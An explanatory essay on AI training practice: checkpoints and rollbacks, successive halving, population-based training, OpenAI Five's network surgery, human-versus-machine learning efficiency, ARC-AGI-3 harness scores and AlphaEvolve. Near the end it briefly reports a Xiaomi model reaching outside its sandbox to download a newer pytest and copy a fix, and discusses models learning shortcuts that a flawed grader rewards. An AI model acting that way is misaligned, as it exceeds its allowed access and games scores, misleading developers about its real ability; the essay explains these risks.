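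Checkpoints are also useful when nothing has gone wrong, because the last version of a network isn't always the best. During the second stage of Go-Explore, Ecoffet and colleagues saved the network about every 14 million frames and tested the most promising copies on 100 games each. They then tested the highest-scoring copy on 1,000 new games. The retest matters because the highest of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

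### When to roll back

In pre-training, the usual sign of trouble is a *loss spike*, a sudden rise in the loss. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and it normally falls fairly smoothly. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open language model, flagged a spike when the loss at a step differed from its median over roughly the most recent 1% of the run by more than five times the normal variation. Training continued through narrow spikes but was rolled back to an earlier checkpoint after a cluster of wide ones.

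Continuing to train doesn't always bring the loss back down after a spike. It didn't for a chemistry model described in *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025). A much lower learning rate prevented the spikes, but it slowed training and left the model with a worse final loss.

Rolling back to the latest checkpoint doesn't always work either. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 375 billion weights whose developers normally did this after a spike in the loss. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Returning to step 199,500 didn't solve the problem, but returning to step 196,000 did. Soon afterwards, the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times and had problems each time, until the developers went back to step 200,000.

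The later checkpoints were plausibly already close to failure. A run restarted 20 steps before a spike has little chance to take a different path, whereas over 500 steps small differences in the calculations have more time to build up. The automatic rule kept returning to the same bad checkpoint, so such a rule needs a limit on how many times it can reuse one. The developers made 40 of these deeper rollbacks in all.

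*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that simple rollbacks didn't stop spikes from coming back. DeepSeek's system therefore rolls back a short way and changes how the model assigns tokens to different parts of the network. It returns to normal training after a while, so the change adds little overhead overall.

It helps to find the cause before rolling back. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* traces two early spikes to faulty training text, such as a single token repeated across a whole passage. Rolling back without removing that text would have fed it to the model again. The report also attributes small, regular dips in the loss to duplicate documents, but says these had no measurable effect on training, so rolling back would have wasted work.

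### When to abandon a weak run

Developers often don't know which learning rate or other settings will work best, so they try several. Training every candidate to the end takes a lot of compute, and many are obviously poor early on. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) describes *successive halving*, which gives every candidate the same small budget, discards the worse half and repeats until one is left.

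Suppose a developer has eight candidate settings to test and a full run takes eight days. The developer saves every run at the end of each round, so the runs that aren't dropped can continue from where they stopped.

| Round | Runs still going | Each run reaches | Run-days added | Runs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | Day 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | Day 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Day 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | Day 8 | 4 | – |

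Stopping some of the eight runs early takes 20 run-days, compared with 64 for training them all to the end. With enough machines, either approach finishes in eight days. Without checkpoints, the surviving runs would have to start again in each round, which would take 32 run-days over 15 days.

The saving is larger with more candidates. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a schedule that starts with 81 candidates and keeps the best third each round, leaving 27, 9, 3 and finally 1. The last candidate trains 81 times as long as those discarded in the first round.

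Successive halving can discard a run that starts slowly but would have finished best. Suppose one run would score 20 on the first day and 70 on the eighth, while four others score 30 on the first day and never get past 50. The method would drop the best run after one day. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that the method depends on early rankings closely matching later ones.

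Li and colleagues work out when it is safe to compare two runs before they finish. If the runs will end with losses of 0.9 and 1.0, the better one is certain to be ahead only once each run's loss is within 0.05 of its final value, which is half the gap between the two final losses. Runs with similar final losses therefore need longer tests, although choosing the worse one also matters less.

Developers rarely know in advance how long to wait before dropping a weak run, so Li and colleagues' method, Hyperband, tries several waiting times. With a maximum of 81 units of training per run, it starts one group of 81 candidate settings at one unit each, trains another group of five for the full 81 units, and runs three more groups between these extremes. Slow starters in the group of five aren't dropped early, but that group can test only a few settings. In their tests, Hyperband was 5 to 30 times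 faster than popular methods that use the results of earlier runs to choose the next settings.

### When to copy a strong run

Successive halving saves money by gradually freeing machines, whereas *population-based training* keeps them in use by replacing weak runs with altered copies of strong ones. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) start several runs with different settings and compare them at intervals.

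Suppose four runs score 40, 35, 20 and 10 at the first comparison. The system replaces the weights of the run that scored 10 with a copy of the weights from the run that scored 40. It also copies the better run's settings with a small change, such as a 20% higher learning rate. Two runs now have the same weights but different learning rates, so the next comparison gives some evidence about which rate works better from that point on.

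The settings can therefore change during training, which successive halving doesn't allow. This helps in reinforcement learning, because a learner that has just reached a new part of a game may need different settings from a beginner. The process takes no longer than one run, although a population of eight would use all 64 run-days in the earlier example. Jaderberg and colleagues report faster learning and better final results on Atari games, StarCraft II and a set of three-dimensional tasks. On machine translation, the method matched or beat settings that experts had tuned heavily.

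Frequent comparisons between runs favour settings that improve the score quickly. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) gives the learning rate as an example. Good schedules chosen by hand often keep it high for much of the run, but lowering it can improve the score straight away. Population-based training may then copy the run that lowered its rate too soon, leaving the whole population worse than a single well-planned run.

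Large runs are often too expensive for either method. Eight full copies of Xiaomi's larger run would cost about $21 million. OpenAI also couldn't afford separate tests of each setting for its Dota system, so it changed settings during the main run, kept the changes that helped and reversed others. This is like having a population of one, but there is less certainty about whether a change caused the improvement that followed.

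### Breakdowns during Xiaomi's run

Xiaomi had only one run of each model, so it had to keep each run going. *MiMo-V2.6* records what interrupted the 30 updates. Most hardware failures were GPU memory errors. The larger model's run restarted after update 14 because the system lost its network connection to the grader. The smaller model's run restarted between updates 15 and 16, after a failure in the machines hosting the cybersecurity tasks.

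Just after a run started or restarted, the system underestimated how long attempts would be because the short ones finished first. It then ran too many at once and filled both the GPU memory and the ordinary memory it used for overflow. One set of tools later produced unusually short attempts, which distorted the estimates again in the second and third updates after a restart.

A restarted run is also slow at first, because it begins without the many long attempts that a continuous run already has under way. In Xiaomi's measurements, collecting the first batch of attempts took about 1.8 times as long as it did in continuous operation. At an average of 4.2 hours per update, the delay would add at most about 3.4 hours to the larger run, or about $70,000 at that run's hourly cost. Xiaomi reduces the wait by filling part of the first batch with saved attempts from the slowest tasks.

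Other failures were unrelated to restarting. At one point a single GPU group received over 30 times the average number of tokens and ran out of memory. Late in the smaller model's run, attempts had become so long that preparing the batch filled the CPU memory.

### Restoring one part of a network

Xiaomi also used a checkpoint to find out why a run was going wrong. Each layer of its larger model contains 384 sections called *experts*, and a component called the *router* sends each token to eight of them. In one reinforcement learning run, the router sent more and more tokens to a few experts. Over the first 20 updates, in the layer the developers examined, the busiest expert's load rose from 6 to 16 times the average, and the share of experts receiving less than a tenth of the average load rose from 0.5% to 22%.

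The two likely explanations were that the experts had deteriorated or that the router had drifted. The developers took the checkpoint from update 20, restored the router's weights to their values before reinforcement learning and left all the other weights alone. The load returned almost to its original balance, and the benchmark scores didn't change. This was good evidence that the changes to the router had caused the imbalance and had contributed little to the model's improvement.

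Going back to the start would also have balanced the load, but it would have erased everything the model had learned in 20 updates, so the developers couldn't have told which of the two explanations was right. They then froze the router's weights so that training could no longer change them. In that run, the load stayed balanced and the scores rose normally.

### Altering OpenAI Five without starting over

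OpenAI faced a different problem with its Dota system because the task kept changing. The game's publisher released new versions, and OpenAI kept adding new information, items and actions. A network trained before these additions had no way to handle them. Starting again each time would have been too slow, so OpenAI altered the trained network and continued training it, a process it called *surgery*. Berner and colleagues count more than twenty successful surgeries in ten months, along with many failures.

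The basic method is to add new parts in a way that has no effect at first. Suppose part of the network calculates 0.5 × health + 0.2 × gold, and OpenAI wants to add the time until a useful item appears. It gives the new input a weight of 0:

0.5 × health + 0.2 × gold + 0 × time

The result is the same as before, so the network plays just as well. Training can then move the 0 up or down if the new information helps.

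Enlarging the network's memory was harder. In August 2018, OpenAI doubled it from 2,048 units to 4,096, which raised the total number of weights from about 44 million to 157 million. If all the new weights had been 0, the new units would have received identical updates and never learned different things. So OpenAI gave the new weights small random values, choosing the largest that didn't noticeably weaken play.

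OpenAI had to introduce new actions gradually. When it first let the network decide when to pay to revive a dead hero, the network used the action badly, then began changing its whole strategy to suit games in which both sides misused the action. OpenAI went back and introduced the action in a small share of games, slowly raising that share to 100%. If the network's skill fell, OpenAI reversed the change and tried again more slowly.

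After each surgery, the system also played for several hours with a learning rate of 0, so that the optimizer's running averages could settle before the weights began to change. Despite these delays, surgery let OpenAI switch to a new version of Dota eight days before the match against the world champions.

In May 2019, after the match, OpenAI trained a new network, Rerun, from scratch using the final version of the game and the final design. Training took two months and used about 20% of the computation that OpenAI Five had used. Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, and it was still improving when OpenAI stopped training it.

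So surgery saved time but probably left the network weaker than a fresh start would have. Berner and colleagues estimate that twenty restarts of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they add that in practice OpenAI would have made fewer changes. Rerun's short training time is also partly misleading, because it used a design OpenAI had worked out during the original ten months. Starting again can be the better choice once the task and the design have stopped changing.

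This also affects how much a system seems to cost. Berner and colleagues point out that researchers usually count only the computation used in the final run and leave out false starts. If OpenAI had started over after five months, that count would have left out the first five months, although OpenAI would still have paid for them.

### What going back cannot undo

Loading a checkpoint restores the learner and a reset restores the sandbox, but neither undoes anything the model did outside the sandbox. When one of Xiaomi's models downloaded a newer version of pytest to copy a fix, deleting the sandbox removed the file but couldn't undo the request to the outside server. That request was harmless, but a payment or an email to a customer would be harder to put right, and the developer would have to deal with it separately.

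A flawed score can affect every checkpoint in the run. Suppose a developer discovers at update 25 that the grader has rewarded a shortcut from the beginning. Going back to update 20 removes only five updates' worth of the habit, and training with the same grader will teach it again. The developer has to correct the grader first. Starting over would then cost about $2.2 million at the price of Xiaomi's larger model. Continuing with the corrected grader is cheaper, but the habit may not disappear completely.

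Choosing between runs can make a flawed score more harmful. If one run in eight finds a loophole, its score may rise fastest. Successive halving would then discard the runs that were learning the task properly, and population-based training would overwrite them with copies of the run that found the loophole. Jaderberg and colleagues' population-based training can use one score to decide which runs to copy and another for the updates. A developer can therefore choose between runs using a separate test, which helps as long as that test doesn't have the same loophole.

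## How machine practice compares with human learning

OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota in ten months, while the world champions it beat had each played for a small part of one lifetime. It learned quickly in calendar time but needed thousands of times more play than they did. Researchers have measured this difference in experience mostly with simpler video games, because a person and a program can play exactly the same game.

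### Learning a game from nothing

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) compares DeepMind's DQN with a professional player at the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. The professional had practised for about two hours. DQN trained on 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, and went back over each frame about eight more times. Its score was still less than 10% of the professional's.

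Two later versions of DQN reached 83% and 96%, but they also needed a great deal of play. The first reached 46% after 231 hours. After two hours, the amount of practice the professional had, it was below 3.5%, compared with about 1.5% for pressing buttons at random.

Two of the researchers also tried Frostbite. After watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube, each beat the professional's average of 4,335 points within 20 minutes of practice. The test was informal and compared single games with an average over 30 games. Frostbite is also an extreme case, since DQN did particularly badly at it but reached human level or better on 29 of 49 Atari games.

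A later study covered many more games. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, had 300 people play a set of 90 simple games and measured how efficiently they learned:

efficiency = share of levels won × levels won per step

In a game called Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. The median person won all five levels in under 1,000 steps. An improved DQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and had not won a third after a million. By the formula, it was at least 1,500 times less efficient. Across the whole set of games, it was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45.

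Much of this gap arises at the start of learning. People usually finished a game within 1,000 moves, while a program of this kind is still moving at random at that point. Tsividis and colleagues point out that the program wasn't designed to learn a game in that few moves.

They also built a program, EMPA, for this. It keeps track of which rules might be true (touching red is fatal, say), seeks out the collisions it would learn most from, and plans its moves using its best guess at the rules. EMPA came within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games. But it received a list of the objects on the screen instead of a picture, and it chose among rules written in the same small language as the games. A machine can therefore learn these games about as fast as a person if it starts with the right expectations, which in this case the researchers supplied.

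Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, found much the same in ten games. Within ten lives, the median person solved nine of the games, and a DQN-type program didn't complete any level. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1, a language model from 2024 with 70 billion weights. It never completed more than one level of any game, and in seven of the ten it often completed none.

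### Learning Atari in two hours

Programs that start with no knowledge of a game now also need much less practice to learn it. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, which practised each of 26 Atari games for about two hours, as long as the human player it was compared with. It learns to predict the result of each button press and uses those predictions to look several moves ahead, so it can try many imagined moves for each real one.

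EfficientZero's median score was 109% on a scale where random play scores 0% and the human player scores 100%. DQN's median on the same games was 96% after 500 times as much play. The table's percentages for single games are calculated from the published scores.

| Game | Random play | Human player | EfficientZero | EfficientZero on the 0–100% scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 414.1 | 1,432% |
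| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.1 | 116% |
| Frostbite | 65.2 | 4,334.7 | 296.3 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 96.7 | 0.1% |

EfficientZero beat the human player on 14 of the 26 games. Its mean score was 194%, but Breakout accounts for 55 percentage points of that, so the median is the better summary. It did worst on games such as Private Eye, where a player has to do many things right before earning any points. Five years after Lake and colleagues used Frostbite as their example, a leading program still scored near the bottom of the scale on it after two hours of practice.

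### The same comparison by the clock

In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) had 20 people play eight games for 100 seconds each, with instructions only about the controls. They then trained two kinds of program on the same games and measured how much play each needed to match the people's average score. At least one kind reached that score in six of the eight games.

The table shows the two games for which the researchers give the amount of play. The last two columns are estimates, assuming that the games ran at 60 frames a second, with one step per frame, and that training ran at the average speed Truong and colleagues measured on a computer with four H100 GPUs.

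| Game | People's play | Program's play | The same in hours | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | 100 seconds (6,000 steps) | 1 million steps | 4.6 hours | About 15 seconds |
| CoinRun | 100 seconds (6,000 steps) | 81 million steps | 375 hours | About 4 minutes |

The programs needed roughly 170 times as much play as a person on Flappy Bird and 13,500 times as much on CoinRun. In elapsed time, the program was faster than people on Flappy Bird but took a little over twice as long on CoinRun. Only one of the two training methods learned Flappy Bird, and only the other reached the human average on CoinRun, so a developer who didn't know which to use would have to pay to run both.

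The human average is also a low target, because it includes people's first fumbling seconds. In elapsed time, machines have a much bigger advantage when a skill takes people years to learn. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself Go and chess, played 21 million games in training. Ye and colleagues calculate that a professional who played five games a day would need 11,500 years to play as many.

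### Unfamiliar games without instructions

Apart from Llama and EMPA, the programs described so far started without any knowledge of the world. A current language model starts with knowledge from pre-training, so the older results are a poor guide to how quickly it will learn something new. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released a test of this speed of learning.

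*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of small puzzle games. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Blind trial and error is of little use because the designers wanted random play to succeed at most once in 10,000 tries, except on some easy opening levels.

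The score for each level depends on how many actions the machine takes compared with a person:

level score = (human actions ÷ machine actions)²

Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. The human figure is the median number of actions among those who finished the level. For example, this might be 20.

| Machine's actions | Human ÷ machine | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 115% (the maximum) |
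| 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 4%, and the attempt ends here |

The maximum prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for failures elsewhere. The paper's text sets it at 115%, as does the official scoring program according to *VISTA* (2026), but the paper's formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the last level is worth five times as much as the first, and a machine that finishes only the first four can't score above 67%.

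Only moves in the game count as actions. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a machine can think for as long as it likes without losing credit. The score therefore measures how much a machine gets out of each action and does not account for time or money.

The "100% human" figure also needs qualifying. When the foundation says that people can solve every game, it means that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. The median for a level excludes everyone who gave up. OpenAI, which has an interest in the comparison, estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores.

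### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

The best model at the test's release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that shows the model each screen, sends its moves to the game and determines what the model can still see on the next turn.

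With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns, and the system replaces the record with a summary when it gets too long (*compaction*). The table gives three of the six settings for how much the model reasons before each move.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
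|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

Keeping Astra's earlier reasoning mattered more than having it reason at length. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no extra reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

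OpenAI had found the reason in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness of the time. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. When the model kept its reasoning and the system summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score rose to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much text.

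The Standard harness is still useful because it is plain and the same for every model, which allows a fair comparison. Other harnesses can contain so much human insight that the score no longer reflects the model's own ability. One harness, which researchers had built around a few of the public games, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on another game but left it at 0% on a third. TNW warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that spread widely, including in its own coverage. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%.

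The Provider Adapter is the more natural harness for comparing Astra with people. It lets the model keep its earlier reasoning, as a person does when working out a puzzle, and adds no hints about the games. With this harness at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

ARC Prize had expected people to still learn more from each attempt than machines, even after machines could finish the games. But on short puzzles with fixed rules, the earlier finding that machines learn little from each attempt no longer holds for the best models. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence, and notes that the real world is far more open-ended than these games.

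One remaining reservation is that developers can train on puzzles that resemble the test. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says this probably happened with the two earlier versions, intentionally or not, because a model could produce and solve millions of similar puzzles. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes such training harder but not impossible.

Astra and the human testers also differed in cost. At the high setting, Astra's run on 55 games cost about $340 a game. The testers earned about $13 a game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

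### How much language each has had

Astra learned each game in fewer actions than a person, but only after an enormous amount of earlier training. OpenAI hasn't said how much text it used for that training. Xiaomi has said how much it used for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, so that figure can stand in for Astra's.

Someone who talks for eight hours at 150 words a minute says 72,000 words. A child who heard that many every day from birth would have heard about 105 million by the age of four. Few children hear close to that many, so this is a generous upper bound. Xiaomi trained its model on 30 trillion tokens, about 290,000 times as many if each token counts as a word.

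The exact ratio depends on which tokens are counted, because some of the 30 trillion stand for images and sound. Counting only the 27 trillion in the text stage, at three-quarters of a word each, gives a ratio of about 190,000.

The child and the model also learn different things. A four-year-old can hold a conversation but can't repair software or explain contract law, and much of the model's text covers subjects like these. The ratio therefore exaggerates how much more text a machine needs just to learn to talk. Even so, the model's quick learning in a new game rests on far more language than any person will meet. At the same generous rate, a person would hear 2.1 billion words in 80 years, about one ten-thousandth of the model's text.

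### Whether childhood and evolution count

A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' article objected that a person playing Frostbite for the first time isn't really a beginner, because she has years of experience with objects that fall, animals that bite and games with levels. DQN started with no experience of objects. On this view, the person and the program were solving different problems, so it is unfair to compare her two hours of practice with its 924.

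Lake and colleagues agreed that people never start from scratch, and said this was their point, because they thought machines shouldn't either. Their reply defends the comparison as a proposal for research, but not as a measure of which learner makes better use of its experience.

A comparison of how much experience people and programs learn from has to include the person's earlier life. The people in *PlayTrain* were 32 years old on average. At 16 waking hours a day, each brought about 190,000 hours of experience to a 100-second game. The program that learned CoinRun had 375 hours in total, so by this count it learned from less experience than the people did.

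Counting sensory input also narrows the language gap. An eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second, or about 72 terabytes over the roughly 16,000 hours that a child is awake before turning four. Thirty trillion tokens, at two bytes each, take up a similar 60 terabytes. Both contain a great deal of repetition, though, and sight can't make up for all the missing words, because blind children also learn to talk.

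Evolution's contribution to human learning is harder to count. Infants don't begin as blank slates. Lake and colleagues cite evidence that at two months, and possibly earlier, infants expect objects to keep existing and not to pass through each other. But anything evolution contributes has to reach each child through the genome, which has about three billion letters, each one of four kinds, and so can hold at most about 750 megabytes. The 375 billion weights of K2-Horizon, at two bytes each, take up a thousand times as much.

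The genome is too small to contain a lifetime of worked examples, but it can contain a plan for a brain that learns quickly about things like objects and other people. Evolution is therefore more like the decades of research behind today's networks and training methods than like pre-training, and nobody counts that research as part of a single model's training.

The table shows how the answer changes with what one counts.

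| What counts as experience | Person | Machine | Which needed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on the new task, for a program that starts from nothing | 100 seconds of CoinRun | 375 hours of CoinRun | Person |
| Practice on the new task, for a pre-trained model | The median number of actions on ARC-AGI-3 | About half as many | Machine |
| All language so far | At most 105 million words by age four | 30 trillion tokens | Person |
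| Everything since birth or the first update | 190,000 waking hours by age 32 | 375 hours, for the CoinRun program | Machine |

The right row depends on the question. Judging whether a brain or a network is the better learner means counting everything, even though the units hardly match. A forecast of how soon a model will master a new job should count only what that job adds, because the pre-training is already done.

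Pre-training also has a speed advantage over childhood, which takes years and has to be repeated for every person. A developer pre-trains a model once and can then copy it onto as many machines as the available chips allow.

### Copies that share what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton regards the copying of weights between models as the main reason digital systems could overtake people. The same weights work on any suitable chip, so two copies of a model can study different things and then exchange the changes to their weights so that each gains what the other learned. Connection strengths from one person's brain would be useless in another's, because no two people's neurons are wired alike.

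OpenAI Five's GPUs shared a change to each of about 159 million weights every two seconds or so. People have to use language instead. A teacher says something, and the pupil has to change the connections in her own brain until she could have said it herself. If a word carries about three bits, which is Ord's estimate for a token in pre-training, a 30-word sentence carries about 90 bits.

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge, has replied that sharing helps only if each copy learns enough from each experience. If a program needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person, a thousand copies that work at human speed and pool their experience would learn, at best, as fast as one person. In practice they would be slower, since larger batches bring diminishing returns.

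For the same reason, the size of the updates that copies exchange is a poor guide to how much they have learned. If the only feedback was whether one attempt passed or failed, a list of 159 million changes holds at most one bit of new information about the task. Hinton's comparison is about how much copies can share, which Huszár's reply distinguishes from how much they have learned that is worth sharing.

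Hinton's argument is clearly stronger in games, because many copies of an AI system can play at once. Huszár's objection is strongest in work such as treating patients or managing a factory, where attempts are slow and can't be run in large numbers.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 complicate both arguments. Within a game, it learned from each action at least as efficiently as most people, which is what Huszár said was missing. But everything it learned about the game was in its notes and reasoning, so there were no weight changes for copies to average.

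Copies can still share such notes by reading them, as people do. They have some advantages over people, because a program can send the whole text to thousands of copies at once and none will forget to read it. But each copy still has to make sense of the notes, and they take up room it needs for its own work.

### How people get past the limit of one lifetime

People were sharing what they learned through language long before AI systems could share what they learn, and language works better than Hinton's comparison suggests. A sentence may hold only 90 bits, but a good teacher uses them to convey something useful. For example, "Don't eat the red berries" can save the life of a learner who might otherwise die finding out by trial and error.

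In a study by Colas and colleagues, some players wrote advice after each game for whoever came next. People who received advice needed a median of 2.25 attempts, compared with 4 for those who didn't. In several of the games, warnings about dangers reduced deaths by between 37% and 67% across both people and the program the researchers had built to learn from advice. Advice helped least in games that depended on quick reactions, which people have to practise for themselves.

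Advice could also do harm, because about 11% of the messages contained mistakes. In one game, a player whose adviser wrongly said that green blocks were dangerous avoided them for the first three episodes, while other players touched them about five times and found them harmless.

The same researchers tested whether knowledge could build up over generations, using copies of their program instead of people. Each copy in the ten-generation chain had only two lives, then wrote advice for the next. Results improved in every game that the first copy hadn't already mastered, though in two of them a later copy sometimes did worse than an earlier one. Writing makes such chains far longer, so an engineer can use calculus without repeating the centuries of failed attempts behind it.

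Language models also benefit from human trial and error, because much of their pre-training text records what people learned that way. When a model repairs a program on its first attempt, part of its efficiency may come from the earlier failures of thousands of programmers.

People can also learn more from an experience after it is over. A climber can think through a route and reject a bad hold without falling off it. The brain also appears to go back over the day during sleep. When a rat runs through a maze, certain cells in its brain fire in a particular order. Neuroscientists have recorded the same cells firing in that order while the rat sleeps, but several times faster.

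Machine-learning researchers use both replay and imagined practice. DQN went back over stored frames from earlier games, and EfficientZero tries out moves using its own predictions of what will happen. For both people and programs, imagined practice is only as good as the predictions it relies on. For example, someone who misunderstands how a car skids can repeatedly rehearse the wrong correction.

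### What a model learns after its release

Michie's matchboxes changed after every game, but a chatbot's weights normally stay the same however many people use it. If a user corrects a mistake on Monday, the model can use the correction for the rest of that conversation, because the correction is part of the text from which it predicts the next token. A new conversation on Tuesday starts from the same weights, without the correction unless the software saved it as text and includes it in the new conversation.

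Astra's scores show that a model can do a great deal within these limits, but the text eventually runs out of room. Compaction helps by summarising the text, but whatever the summary leaves out is lost. A model that works on a job for months would have to summarise its summaries many times over, and the ARC-AGI-3 games are too short to test how well that works.

Astra can also save what it learns as files. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let it write and run its own programs while it played. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Such files can outlast the conversation, and any other copy of the model can run them. The human testers had no such tools, so these results aren't comparable with theirs.

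To get such lessons into the weights, a developer has to train the model again. Companies can train on records of past conversations where their terms allow it, and all users then get the result in the next version. A company whose users accept or reject each suggestion could in principle repeat the process every day.

Developers have good reasons to update a model more slowly. Most users never say whether an answer turned out to be right, and those who do may reward flattery. New training can also damage old skills. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on hard problems, it became much worse at easier ones. Safety tests apply only to the weights tested, so a model that changes daily needs daily testing.

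Some 2026 work bears on these problems, although none of it comes from a model in everyday use. In Light and colleagues' method, a model trains on its own explanations of what went wrong and doesn't need a score for the update. That would suit a model whose users rarely give scores, but the gains stopped after about 20 updates, and a model in use would have to keep learning for years.

Morris and colleagues' result suggests a way to protect old skills. If 13 adjustable numbers can hold a useful improvement, a developer could keep a small set of extra numbers for each customer and leave the main weights alone. But those 13 numbers mostly helped a model use mathematics it had already learned. A new employee also has to learn things that nobody outside the company knows, such as which supplier always delivers late. For now, a model has to keep such facts in its notes.

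## Using AI to run the experiments that improve AI

Even with fixed weights, a language model can use trial and error to improve something other than itself. It can rewrite part of a program, run a test, keep the change if the result is better and try again from there. If developers use that program to train AI models, those models may be cheaper or better.

In this kind of search, each attempt consists of proposing one change to a program and testing it. Resetting is easy because the previous version still exists. The search stores its improvements in the program, not in the weights of the model that proposed the changes. Engineers have always improved AI by trying changes and keeping the ones that work, but a person can think up and run only so many experiments in a week.

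### How AlphaEvolve searches for better programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve automates most of this work. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what the user has to provide: a working program, which can be very crude, with marks around the parts that may change, and an *evaluator*, a function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps:

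1. It draws a "parent" program from a database of earlier ones, plus several others for inspiration, and puts their code and scores into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes a change, listing the exact lines to remove and the lines to put in their place.
3. The evaluator scores the changed program. Small, easy tests can come first, so that only promising programs go on to longer ones, much as successive halving drops weak training runs early.
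4. The system stores promising programs with their scores, and any of them can become a parent later.

The database keeps a variety of programs as possible parents, because the highest scorer may not lead to the best result. One program might score 90 and have no room to improve, while a differently designed one scores 80 and could eventually reach 120. To preserve variety, the database uses ideas from two older methods. *MAP-Elites* sorts candidates by traits such as length and keeps the best of each kind, so a short program that scores 80 can stay alongside a long one that scores 90. *Island* methods develop several populations mostly apart, so that one early success can't take over all of them. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the aim as a balance between variety and score.

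AlphaEvolve learns much more from each attempt than its predecessor, FunSearch, which needed millions of proposals from small language models. AlphaEvolve uses stronger models, gives them more background information, and needs only thousands of proposals. Testing a single program can therefore take about 100 hours of computing, whereas FunSearch's tests had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor.

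Long tests can still slow the search, because each change builds on earlier ones. AlphaEvolve's best-known result took 15 successive changes to the starting program. At 100 hours per test, 15 tests in a row would take about two months on one machine, or 15 hours if each test could be split evenly among 100 machines.

Novikov and colleagues also asked the model to improve the original program every time, without showing it any later versions. The search did worse on both problems they tested, which suggests that the gains come from building on earlier attempts and not only from making many of them.

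### What AlphaEvolve found

The result that took 15 changes is a way of multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks use for most of their calculations. The schoolbook method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. A method based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work takes 49, and for 56 years nobody found a better one that worked for ordinary numbers and could be reused on larger matrices. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48. It uses complex numbers, which take more work to multiply, so it isn't a ready-made way to speed up training.

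The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Outsiders can check these answers directly because the team published them, but the results for Google's own computing are harder for them to check.

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Gain reported by Google DeepMind | Wider effect |
|---|---|---|
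| How a matrix calculation is split into blocks when training Gemini, Google's language model | 23% faster on average | 1% less training time |
| How data centres choose a machine for each job | Better than the existing rule on recent workloads | 0.7% of Google's computing capacity recovered |
| A core calculation in a language model already in use | 32% faster | Not reported |
| A circuit in a Google AI chip | Unnecessary bits removed | Other design tools later found the same saving |

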